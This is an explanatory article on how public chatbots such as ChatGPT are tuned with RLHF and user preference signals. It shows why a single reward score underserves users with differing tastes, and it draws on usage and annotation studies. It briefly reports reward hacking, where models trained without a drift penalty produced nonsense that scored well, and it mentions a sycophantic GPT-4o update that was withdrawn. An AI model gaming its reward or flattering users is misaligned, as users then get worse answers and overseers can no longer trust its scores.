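# Tuning a chatbot used by millions of people to a single preference signal

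## How a public chatbot is deployed and tuned

A public chatbot is an app or website where anyone can type a question in ordinary language and a language model writes an answer. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which words come next. The best-known public chatbot is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, offers another called Meta AI.

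A chatbot company trains one model, or a handful, for all its customers and adjusts it until people tend to like the answers. To do this, it uses preference signals, which are recorded signs that a person liked or disliked an answer, such as a choice between two answers or a click on a thumbs-up button. The company gathers these signals from many people, condenses them into a score, and trains the chatbot further to give answers that score well. But people want different things from a chatbot, and a single score ranks the answers the same way for everyone. Researchers and companies disagree about how much this harms users with unusual tastes and what a company should do instead.

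ChatGPT's weekly users have grown quickly, by OpenAI's own counts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the number as 100 million in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI reported more than 900 million early in 2026, one billion on 6 August in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and 1.2 billion on 29 September in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). On these round numbers, the last 200 million arrived in under eight weeks. In December OpenAI told reporters that the total was still above 1.2 billion and that more than 100 million people paid, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), so roughly eleven users in twelve pay nothing. At this scale, a change that makes answers worse for one user in a hundred affects twelve million people within a week.

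### A few models for everyone

When someone sends ChatGPT a message, OpenAI's servers run the text through the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that determine which words come out. Everyone using the same model shares the same weights. Their answers can still differ, partly because the model picks its words with some randomness, but mostly because the input differs. The input includes the user's messages, any personal settings or memories that the product adds, and the system prompt, which is a set of instructions the company places before the conversation.

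A company can change a chatbot's manner without any training by editing its system prompt. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT‑5.2 Instant more conversational, a change listed in its *Model Release Notes*. Replacing the model's weights takes longer. When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o in April 2025, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night as a stopgap, then needed about 24 hours to restore the previous model, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

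ChatGPT runs on a few shared models. In August 2026 OpenAI put Plus and Pro subscribers on GPT‑5.6 Sol, for both quick and slower replies, and made GPT‑5.6 Luna the default for the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. A successor, GPT‑6.2 Sol, began to reach the paid plans in November, and Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) noted that the announcement left out Free and Go. The model a person gets therefore depends on their plan, not their preferences. OpenAI also treats users differently by age. For users it believes to be under 18, it trained GPT‑5.6 to avoid romantic roleplay, among other things, and added further protections around the model. OpenAI set those limits as a policy for the group rather than learning them from the group's preferences.

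Updates reach everyone on a plan, usually over several days. In the year after GPT‑4o entered ChatGPT, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each of which combined many small training changes. Users cannot keep an old version for long. When OpenAI removed the GPT‑5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued with their successors. OpenAI generally retires models two generations back, which frees computing capacity. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) collected complaints from subscribers who found that the newer models wrote worse or summarised too much. A few posts don't show how many people agree, but they do show that a replacement OpenAI considers better is not better for every subscriber.

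Before OpenAI releases an update, it runs the candidate model on sets of test questions in mathematics, coding and chat, has experienced staff talk to it at length, and tests its safety. Finally, it runs an A/B test, giving randomly chosen users different versions of the product and comparing the average results. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. Because users are assigned at random, the two groups should be similar, so a difference in their averages is probably due to the model rather than the users.

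An entry in OpenAI's release notes illustrates how an observation about users in general turns into a setting for each of them. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT‑5.2 Thinking, a model that works through a problem before it replies, spent at its Standard and Light levels, because the company had observed that users prefer faster responses. People who wanted more thought could still choose the Extended level, but OpenAI had accidentally shortened that too and did not restore the old setting until 4 February.

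### From judgements to training

System prompts and settings work on a model whose habits training has already formed. OpenAI says it starts with a base model that has learned from large amounts of text, trains it on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score. For chatbots, much of that score comes from people, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, divides RLHF into three steps.

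The company begins by collecting judgements. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. This method is attractive because most people can tell which of two condolence letters they would rather receive, but very few could write down rules for a good one. Casper and colleagues express the step as $y = f(H, x, \epsilon)$, where $x$ is the pair of answers, $y$ is the recorded choice, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $H$ is the human. Many people do the judging, but the formula represents them as a single person whose choices vary randomly.

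The second step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The company adjusts the model until its scores agree as closely as possible with the recorded human choices. Training the chatbot needs far more ratings than any staff could supply, so the reward model provides them instead.

In the third step the chatbot practises. It writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The procedure does not chase the score alone. It maximises something of the form

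$$\text{average of } \big[\, r(x) - \beta \cdot \text{drift}(x) \,\big],$$

where $r(x)$ is the score of answer $x$, the drift term measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which models without it often learned to produce nonsense that scored well, a case of reward hacking: raising the score by exploiting a flaw in how the system measures quality, without giving better answers. The price of the penalty is that the starting model, with whatever biases it took from web text, keeps a strong influence on the finished one.

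Companies usually repeat this process. As the chatbot changes, it writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores for them become unreliable. The company therefore collects fresh judgements on the new answers.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Fitting a reward model to choices requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

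$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two answers, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. If $r(A) = 1.5$ and $r(B) = 0.5$, the difference is 1 and A has a predicted 73% chance of winning the comparison, the same as with scores of 11.5 and 10.5. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

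Training fits the reward model's scores to people's choices. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A. The score gap that makes this result most probable is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1, so the reward model should learn to score A about one point above B. This is the textbook method. OpenAI's 2025 account of its training gives no formula, so the method used for ChatGPT may differ.

A comparison records which answer won but not how much better it was. Casper and colleagues give an example with a single evaluator. Answers of type A are always worth 1 to her. Answers of type B are worth 10, but she notices their value only 40% of the time and otherwise rates them 0. Her ratings of B average 4, four times her rating of A. Yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit would score A higher, by about 0.4, and chatbot training would then favor A.

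The formula also has no term for the user, only for A, B and their scores. The 73 votes out of 100 could come from a hundred people who all lean mildly towards A and would each pick it about three times in four, or from 73 people who always want A and 27 who always want B. The reward model learns the same gap of 1 in both cases, although in the second the ranking is backwards for 27 people.

An individual user's preferences can affect the reward model's score only through the prompt. The model scores an answer to a particular prompt, so if the prompt asks for a long explanation, a long explanation can score well. The lack of a term for the individual user most affects default behaviour, meaning how the chatbot answers someone who has changed no settings and given no instructions.

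### Several scores, each for everybody

A chatbot that aimed only at pleasing its raters would have obvious faults, and companies do not train on one score in that crude sense. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its reward signals take into account whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. It added that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour that comes out at the end, though it did not publish the weights. In the simplest arrangement the total is a weighted sum,

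$$R(x) = w_1\, r_{\text{correct}}(x) + w_2\, r_{\text{safe}}(x) + w_3\, r_{\text{liked}}(x) + \dots$$

The combined score includes several objectives, but it ranks answers the same way for every user, even when their tastes differ. Suppose a short answer and a long answer to the same medical question are equally correct and safe, and most raters prefer the short one. If the weight on liking, $w_3$, is positive, the short answer ranks higher for everyone, including a patient who wants more detail. Raising or lowering $w_3$ does not help her. Adding a signal for thoroughness might rank the long answer higher, but it would do so for people who want the short one too. To serve both, either the scores or the weights would have to depend on who is asking.

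Whether a drug dose is right does not depend on the reader's taste, so for correctness a company should want one score for everyone. The same is mostly true of safety, with exceptions such as the rules for teenagers. A single score is a problem for helpfulness and liking, because two people can disagree about an answer without either being mistaken.

Casper and colleagues argue that a single reward function "cannot represent a diverse society of humans". They say current techniques treat differences between evaluators as noise, so when preferences differ the majority wins, possibly at the expense of under-represented groups. They call this a fundamental limitation, meaning one that a company could overcome only with a method that is no longer RLHF. That classification seems too strong given other parts of their survey. They list algorithms that model several evaluators explicitly, or that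 tune a model to individuals, as improvements on majority rule, and such algorithms can still collect judgements, fit a reward and train on it, as RLHF does. They also describe the line between fundamental and tractable problems as soft. They do establish a limit on RLHF that uses a single reward function for everyone.

In three earlier studies, pairs of annotators, or an annotator and a researcher, agreed on between 63% and 77% of judgements. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so these rates are not high. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or error, which pooling many judgements rightly averages away, and some comes from real differences in what people want. An agreement rate cannot separate the two, and neither can a tally of votes with no record of who cast them.

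## Who uses public chatbots and how far they disagree

To tell carelessness from real differences in what people want, researchers have to look at what people use a chatbot for and whether they still disagree when they ask it the same thing.

### What people ask for

OpenAI supplies most of the public figures on how people use ChatGPT. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and took one message from each. No researcher read the messages. One program removed names and other identifying details, and a small language model, GPT‑5 mini, followed written instructions to sort each message into one of 24 categories. The model was also given the ten preceding messages, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. The team checked the model's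 labels against human ones on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them. The sample leaves out users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, logged-out users, and company and school accounts.

Three broad topics account for about 77% of use: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. The mix shifted a good deal within a year.

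| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas) | about 29% | about 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

In about two thirds of writing messages, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they supply. In the rest, they ask for something new. A model that rewrites freely may please someone who needs a cover letter from scratch but annoy someone who only wanted the commas fixed. Requests for tutoring or teaching make up 10.2% of all messages, computer programming 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

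The share of messages that looked work-related fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. The number of these messages more than tripled over that year, but messages unrelated to work grew eightfold. Most of the shift came from existing users changing their habits rather than from new users. The trend continued in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Use of images and other media has also kept rising. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put it at 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

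Other chatbots attract a different mix of users. Chatterji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with its chatbot Claude. They compare this with 4.2% for ChatGPT, but that figure is a share of all messages, not just work messages. A fairer comparison is with technical help, which includes programming and made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2025. The gap is still about threefold, and Chatterji and colleagues think part of it comes from the two products having different kinds of users. A company that tunes its chatbot to its average user is therefore tuning it to the particular mix of people its own product attracts.

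### Who the users are

ChatGPT's early users were mostly men, judging by their first names. In the first few months after launch, about 80% of weekly users whose names Chatterji and colleagues could classify had typically masculine ones, and by June 2025 the share was 48%. They also found that weekly users as a share of people with internet access grew disproportionately between May 2024 and May 2025 in countries with a GDP per head of $10,000 to $40,000. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, reports that adoption grew more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Growth rates tend to be higher where use starts low, so this does not mean that most new users live in poor countries.

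The user base has since broadened. In the 2025 study, users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages from people who gave their age, but by mid-2026 OpenAI found that people over 35 were sending a growing share in nearly every country. In June 2026, more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

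All of these numbers come from OpenAI, which sells the product. Six of the seven people who wrote the 2025 paper list OpenAI as an affiliation, and outsiders cannot check the paper's results against the conversations. OpenAI regularly publishes statistics that anyone can download, including *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, but these are shares and rankings, not conversations. The team also released most of its sorting instructions, so other researchers can apply the same method to conversations they obtain elsewhere.

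Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (the same title as the OpenAI paper), paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their ChatGPT histories. They sorted the resulting 202,590 conversations with OpenAI's categories and found that 28.8% were practical guidance, 22.0% seeking information and 21.5% writing, all close to OpenAI's worldwide figures. This is a useful but partial check on those figures, because the sorting relied on an OpenAI model and OpenAI's instructions, and a flaw in either would affect both studies.

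They then grouped the conversations by similarity, without preset categories, and found that the most common topics differed by country. Health and wellness was the largest group in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%), while translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan (7.2%). Current affairs came second in Nigeria (7.0%). Religion was a prominent theme in Nigeria and Pakistan but not in India or Brazil, and self-reflection reached the top fifteen only in Brazil. The participants were paid online workers, two thirds of them men and many of them students, so these percentages don't describe whole countries. They do show that a broad category such as "practical guidance" can hide a lot of variety.

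Estimates of how people use chatbots can depend more on the sample than on the country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that self-expression, which covers chitchat, personal reflection and role play, made up 41% of Australian WildChat users' conversations outside work, against 11% in OpenAI's worldwide data. The gap is probably there because people who use a research project's free chatbot and agree to share their conversations are unusual, rather than because Australians are. In another set of users, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that roleplay made up 6.4% of use, while Chatterji and colleagues had found 0.4% for games and role play. *Bowling with ChatGPT* also found that people brought a wider range of topics to ChatGPT over time, so one person can use it in several ways.

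### The same question, different judgements

A reward model can handle people using a chatbot for different purposes without much difficulty, because it scores each answer to a particular prompt. It works less well when two people type the same prompt and prefer different answers.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains people's judgements of chatbot answers along with detailed information about the people themselves. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Each person filled in a survey and was asked to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something people around them argue over. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message in 50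 words or fewer. The person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The models, which included GPT‑4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, but there is less reason to think that people's disagreements have changed.

The survey asked people how important various qualities were in a chatbot. They largely agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed on whether it should reflect their own values. Scores for that quality averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, compared with about 15 for the more objective qualities.

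Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even within clusters of near-identical prompts. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked "Does God exist?" Fourteen people is a very small sample, though. The models also answered live, so the participants did not all rate the same text, and some of the disagreement may come from differences in the answers.

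Model rankings also varied by participants' region and by conversation topic. Mistral‑7B, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. One small open model did well on controversial topics and poorly on ordinary ones, while Claude 2 showed the reverse. Rankings based on random samples of 100 people were also noisy, so chance may account for part of the regional shifts.

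In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a person's top choice when it appeared alongside three others. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice, but people still preferred another answer more often than not. One person can prefer one model on recipes and another on politics, so this doesn't mean that 55% of Americans consistently favoured a different model. The 45% figure is a rough ceiling on the share of choices a company could win by picking one of these models for everyone.

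Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group picks the model for everybody. A panel of 100 white participants tended to pick models that did better on average across the whole sample than those a representative panel picked, but non-white participants fared worse.

### How people's preferences compare with the models' answers

PRISM's participants could choose only among the answers models gave them. Researchers at Meta suspected that those answers were too alike to reveal what people wanted. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) tested this with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country.

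The team prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each person 20 of them in a local language. Each prompt came with four answers, three of which were written to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them. The fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most of the prompts used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize personal autonomy.

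Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant scale and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, most people came out near the middle, but a substantial number fell clearly into each of the four corners formed by the two scales. Because preferences varied within each country, a separate model for each country would still have given many people answers that didn't suit them.

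Some of this spread is probably noise. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two scales, or roughly seven for each. Someone with no leaning who picked at random among the three written answers seven times would still land at least 0.2 from the middle about a quarter of the time. Careless picking also pulls averages towards the middle. The survey is therefore better evidence that people differ than of how many belong in each corner.

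The 21 models hardly differed in the values their answers leaned towards. The researchers gave them all the same prompts, had another model judge the values in each answer, and repeated this 20 times. In English, nearly every result leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both scales, and even that figure overstates the match because it includes people more secular than every model. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The judge agreed with the known labels on only 80% to 91% of test cases, but errors of that size would not by themselves make 21 models lean the same way.

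Tuning relies on people's comparisons of the models' own answers. When the team drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. If all four answers are secular, a religious user's choice among them doesn't show whether they would have preferred a traditional one. Collecting more votes or recording who cast them doesn't solve this.

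Zhang and colleagues tested how much this limits training. They had a judging model choose the answer to each PRISM prompt that was closest to one set of values, as if every user held them, then tried to steer Llama models towards those values with four standard methods. All four largely failed with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, and the further-trained models beat their earlier versions about as often as chance. Models could already produce the missing answers but rarely did so unasked. When the researchers instead asked one model for four responses representing diverse values and used those as the answers, the further-trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

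The team then used the same method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. It holds 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, while most datasets of this kind have one annotator for each prompt. Researchers can therefore see whether the same people repeatedly agree with each other. They can also read the explanations annotators gave for their choices in 44% of comparisons.

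Neither study measures how often ordinary users disagree about ordinary answers. PRISM steered people towards controversy, and Zhang and colleagues wrote answers to bring out differences in values. Both probably find more disagreement than a company would see on a typical day, when many prompts are requests for a recipe or a corrected paragraph. But companies that show users near-identical answers will underestimate how much they disagree.

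### Tasks, style and values

People who type the same prompt may disagree about which response is best because they have different tasks, style preferences, or values. The cause matters because users can resolve some of these disagreements, but not others, by adding context. The studies do not measure how much each cause contributes.

A beginner who asks "How should I train for a marathon?" and hopes only to finish needs a different plan from someone trying to qualify for Boston. If each of them adds a sentence about their running, most people would agree on which plan suits whom, so context settles nearly all of a disagreement about tasks. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that users often supply such context unprompted. One of them read 400 conversations that the classifier had marked as expressive and found that nearly all contained a request, which was shaped by what people disclosed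 about themselves. For example, a user in Brazil pasted in a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation, then described a religious role they were preparing for and an illness that made it hard to fulfil, so explaining the verse alone would not have been enough.

Style is different because the prompt rarely mentions it. Two people who ask "Summarise this article" may have the same purpose, yet one wants five bullet points and the other a paragraph. On average, PRISM's participants gave higher scores to longer answers, numbered lists and answers that ended with a question, and lower scores to answers with more line breaks or phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". But these features, together with refusals, explained only about 6% of the variation in scores, so a format rule that is right on average predicts little about how any one person will rate an answer. Users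 can ask for the format they want, if they know what it is and bother to say so. Asking them in advance may work less well, because Kirk and colleagues found only a weak relation between the qualities people called important in the survey and the ones they credited when rating real answers. They suspect that the design of the task may be part of the reason.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate disagreement over values with the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". One person would like a reply that draws on their faith, while another would find that intrusive and prefer to hear that healing takes time. If the first person mentions that they have been praying, a chatbot can reply in religious terms without making anyone else worse off. In this case, more context settles the disagreement, although a grieving person may not think to provide it.

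Context helps less when people disagree about how a chatbot should behave. Some PRISM participants wanted a model that would argue against "woke" opinions, while others wanted one that stayed neutral. If a user who has made their own view clear asks whether abortion is wrong, the company knows which answer that user would rate highest. It still has to decide whether a chatbot should take a side, and whether it should take a different side with the next person who asks.

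## How feedback is collected from users and who gives it

A company can learn about these disagreements only from what its product records, and most users give no sign of what they thought of an answer. Other users may give a deliberate sign, such as clicking a button, or behave in a way that somebody has to interpret, such as asking the same question again in different words.

### Buttons, emoji and side-by-side choices

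Users of ChatGPT and Claude can rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, Chatterji and colleagues do not report what share of answers users rate, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. They sampled one in 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and found about 60,000 answers that a user had rated and then followed with another message. Consumers sent 451 million messages a day at the start of that period and 2.6 billion at the end. If growth was steady, that makes about 450 billion messages over the year and 45 million in the sample, so users rated roughly one answer in 750, or 0.13%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because this count leaves out people who rated an answer and then left.

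Thumbs-up made up 86% of the ratings, but the share of answers that pleased people could be different, since pleased and annoyed users may not be equally likely to click. Ratings also don't include a reason, so a thumbs-down can be for a wrong date, a preachy tone or a slow reply. Chatterji and colleagues had GPT‑5 classify the user's next message after each rating. After a thumbs-up, satisfied messages were 9.5 times as common as dissatisfied ones. After a thumbs-down, the two were about equally common, so either many people who click thumbs-down are otherwise content or the classifier missed many complaints.

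Some chat apps let people react to a chatbot's message with an emoji, as they would to a friend's. Researchers at Meta reported that about 0.1% of answers received one of these, the Love Reaction. An emoji records a feeling that may have little to do with the quality of the answer. For example, a user may put a heart on a reply about her new baby because she is happy about the baby.

ChatGPT also sometimes shows users two answers to the same prompt and lets them choose the better one. OpenAI can fit the Bradley–Terry formula directly to these choices. It can also show the pairs to randomly chosen users instead of waiting for someone to feel strongly enough to rate an answer, so it largely controls how often these comparisons occur. But a user in a hurry may pick whichever answer is shorter or comes first, and someone who dislikes both can only choose the less bad one. Public voting sites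 such as Chatbot Arena collect the same kind of choice, although people go there to test models.

### What users write next

People also give feedback in words, by writing "that's wrong" or "thanks", or by repeating the request with more detail. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts this feedback into one category for praise and four for negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. These messages can be hard to interpret. If someone asks for a chart and then writes "Could you label the y-axis?", the first chart may have been a poor answer, or the user may not have thought about labels until they saw it.

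In *WILDREWARD* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to build a reward model from users' follow-up messages alone. They had gpt‑oss‑120b, an open model from OpenAI, classify the user's next message in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat. It labelled about 82% of them neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers then read 200 of the messages themselves and found that 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, so about 70% of all follow-ups were unrelated requests.

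Other studies have reached very different counts. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Chatterji and colleagues found more than four satisfied messages for every dissatisfied one in July 2025, while Peng's sample had seventeen dissatisfied messages for every satisfied one. Different users and newer models may explain part of the gap, but much of it probably comes from the labelling rules. Peng and colleagues instructed their classifier to label messages neutral unless there was explicit evidence otherwise, whereas Liu and colleagues counted a rephrased request as a complaint. OpenAI did not disclose the instructions for the classifier used in Chatterji's study.

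People can agree on these labels if they have clear definitions and enough context. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two members of Liu's team labelled every user message in 54 conversations as positive, negative or neither, with a kappa of 0.74. OpenAI's in-house annotators reached only 0.20 when they judged satisfaction in 149 cases, but they saw the user's messages without the chatbot's answer. The classifier's agreement with the annotators' majority label was lower still, at 0.14. Liu and colleagues also had a small model, GPT‑4o mini, label whole conversations, and it chose the correct label out of three only 55% of the time.

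### Clear feedback that misleads

Even a message that is easy to classify can be a bad guide for training. Peng and colleagues found users complaining when the chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. When they read these prompts, they found that users tended to praise a model for answering an inappropriate request. Some Chatbot Arena users used praise to encourage the model to break its safety rules.

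Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in each group that Liu and colleagues sampled, whether users had praised the answer, criticised it or done neither. But an experiment by Peng and colleagues shows that rare cases can have a large effect on a reward model.

They first had to deal with the fact that a follow-up message concerns one answer, whereas Bradley–Terry needs a choice between two. They graded each answer from 1 (the user explicitly rejected it) to 4 (the user was explicitly satisfied) and trained the reward model to predict the chance that the grade $y$ would be above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

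$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

If those chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

The training set contained about 186,000 graded answers. Before training, the team used gpt‑oss‑120b to find complaints about justified refusals and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the total. On test pairs where the prompt was dangerous and the better answer was a refusal, the smaller of their two reward models chose correctly 90.4% of the time. A version trained without the corrections chose correctly 28.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Refusals are rare, so a few hundred labels probably contained much of the information about refusals that the model could learn from.

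The corrections also made the model less likely to choose a helpful answer when that was the better response to a harmless prompt. It did so 72.0% of the time, compared with 97.0% without the corrections. Users who object to refusals are sometimes right, and a company that discounts their complaints can end up with a chatbot that refuses too much.

The two teams reached different conclusions about whether follow-up messages are worth training on. Peng and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write eight answers to each prompt, scored the answers with their reward model, and trained Llama towards the best and away from the worst. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions that another model grades, rose from 55.7% to 63.5%.

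Liu and colleagues got mixed results from a more direct method, which makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. On WildBench, another set of hard user questions, the small open model Vicuna‑7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on feedback from Chatbot Arena users, and to 24.3 after training on WildChat feedback instead.

They also tried to use the content of the complaints. They had GPT‑4o mini rewrite each criticised answer to take the user's complaint into account, and trained on the rewrites. For comparison, they had it answer the original prompt again without seeing the complaint. With WildChat data, the rewrites gave Vicuna a better score on MT‑Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions (6.86 against 6.38), but a worse score on WildBench (23.4 against 28.0). One of their explanations is that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes follows explicit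 instructions less closely.

Another test suggests a further reason. The researchers used a reward model to compare the rewrites with the fresh answers for the Chatbot Arena prompts. The rewrites won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but only 19% when it was given just the original prompt. A complaint adds information about what one user wanted, so training on the rewrites turns that user's request into the chatbot's default behaviour.

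The better result in Peng's study may be partly due to how the team labelled its data. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt‑oss‑120b to grade the answer using its own judgment. An unknown share of the "user feedback" is therefore the model's judgment, which could make the data cleaner but less representative of what users thought.

### Retries, silence and return visits

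ChatGPT users can ask for a new answer to the same prompt, and the product can record these requests and which version the user continued from. Companies have published little about how often people do this. The reason for a request also matters, since someone choosing a name for a dog may ask for another list because the first one was good.

Conversations usually end without the user reacting to the last answer. A user who got a working recipe and one who gave up in frustration can leave the same record, and a classifier that infers satisfaction from the user's next message has no message to classify. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that used the length of users' replies as a sign of satisfaction, but users can also write long replies to complain.

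A company can also track whether people come back, which, unlike clicks, covers everyone with an account. For their study of growth, Chatterji and colleagues had each user's daily message counts since ChatGPT's launch. But a return visit cannot be credited to any one answer, because someone who comes back on Tuesday may have read thirty answers on Monday, some of them bad. People may also return out of habit, because they have an essay due, or because the chatbot flatters them. Return visits are useful for comparing two versions of a product, but they provide little information for training a reward model to choose between answers.

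### Hired annotators

Companies also pay annotators to judge answers according to written guidelines. Annotators judge whatever the company assigns them, so the company does not depend on which users choose to give feedback. The guidelines can require annotators to check facts and to prefer a correct refusal, which would deal with the complaints that misled Peng's reward model.

Annotators usually have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, though. An annotator can judge whether a marathon training plan looks good, but the user knows whether it fits her week. Judging an answer accurately can also require an expert, which is partly why Chatterji and colleagues left the chatbot's answers out of their annotators' task.

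Guidelines also make annotators agree more than users would. If the guidelines favour short answers, an annotator who likes long ones will still choose the short one. High agreement may therefore mean that the company wrote clear instructions, and it is weak evidence that users want the same thing.

Peng and colleagues built a test of whether reward models could predict real users' reactions. They collected about 1,000 examples, and two of the researchers checked the complaints. If either thought a complaint reflected personal preference rather than a poor answer, they removed the example as noise, which left 948. This is reasonable for a test of general quality, but it discards the cases where a single score for everyone is most likely to be wrong.

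In the same study, the team built pairs of training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the set with more users consistently produced a better reward model. However, they measured this on a benchmark that has one correct choice for each comparison. Adding users may raise such a score by averaging out individual quirks, without making the reward model any better at serving people who disagree.

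### Ratings by type of conversation

Feedback also depends on what people are talking about. Chatterji and colleagues worked out how many satisfied messages there were for each dissatisfied one, by topic:

| Topic | Good messages for each bad one | Good as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Self-expression | more than 7 | more than 87% |
| Technical help | 2.7 | 73% |
| Images and other media | 1.7 | 63% |

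This may mean that ChatGPT is better at chatting than at fixing code. But pleasantries are normal in a friendly chat, while someone making a picture expects to ask for changes. The classifier's poor agreement with human judges is another reason not to rely heavily on the exact ratios.

If a company pools ratings of single answers from all topics, these differences can distort the reward model. The model may attribute the high ratings of friendly chats to features common in them, such as a warm tone or a closing question, and then score a warm answer to a programming question above a terse one, even though no programmer preferred it. Scoring every answer in a friendly chat higher by the same amount would do no harm, because the chatbot cannot choose the user's prompt and only the ranking of answers to the same prompt matters. Side-by-side choices avoid this distortion because both answers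 respond to the same prompt. With ratings of single answers, the company has to compare each rating with what is normal for its topic.

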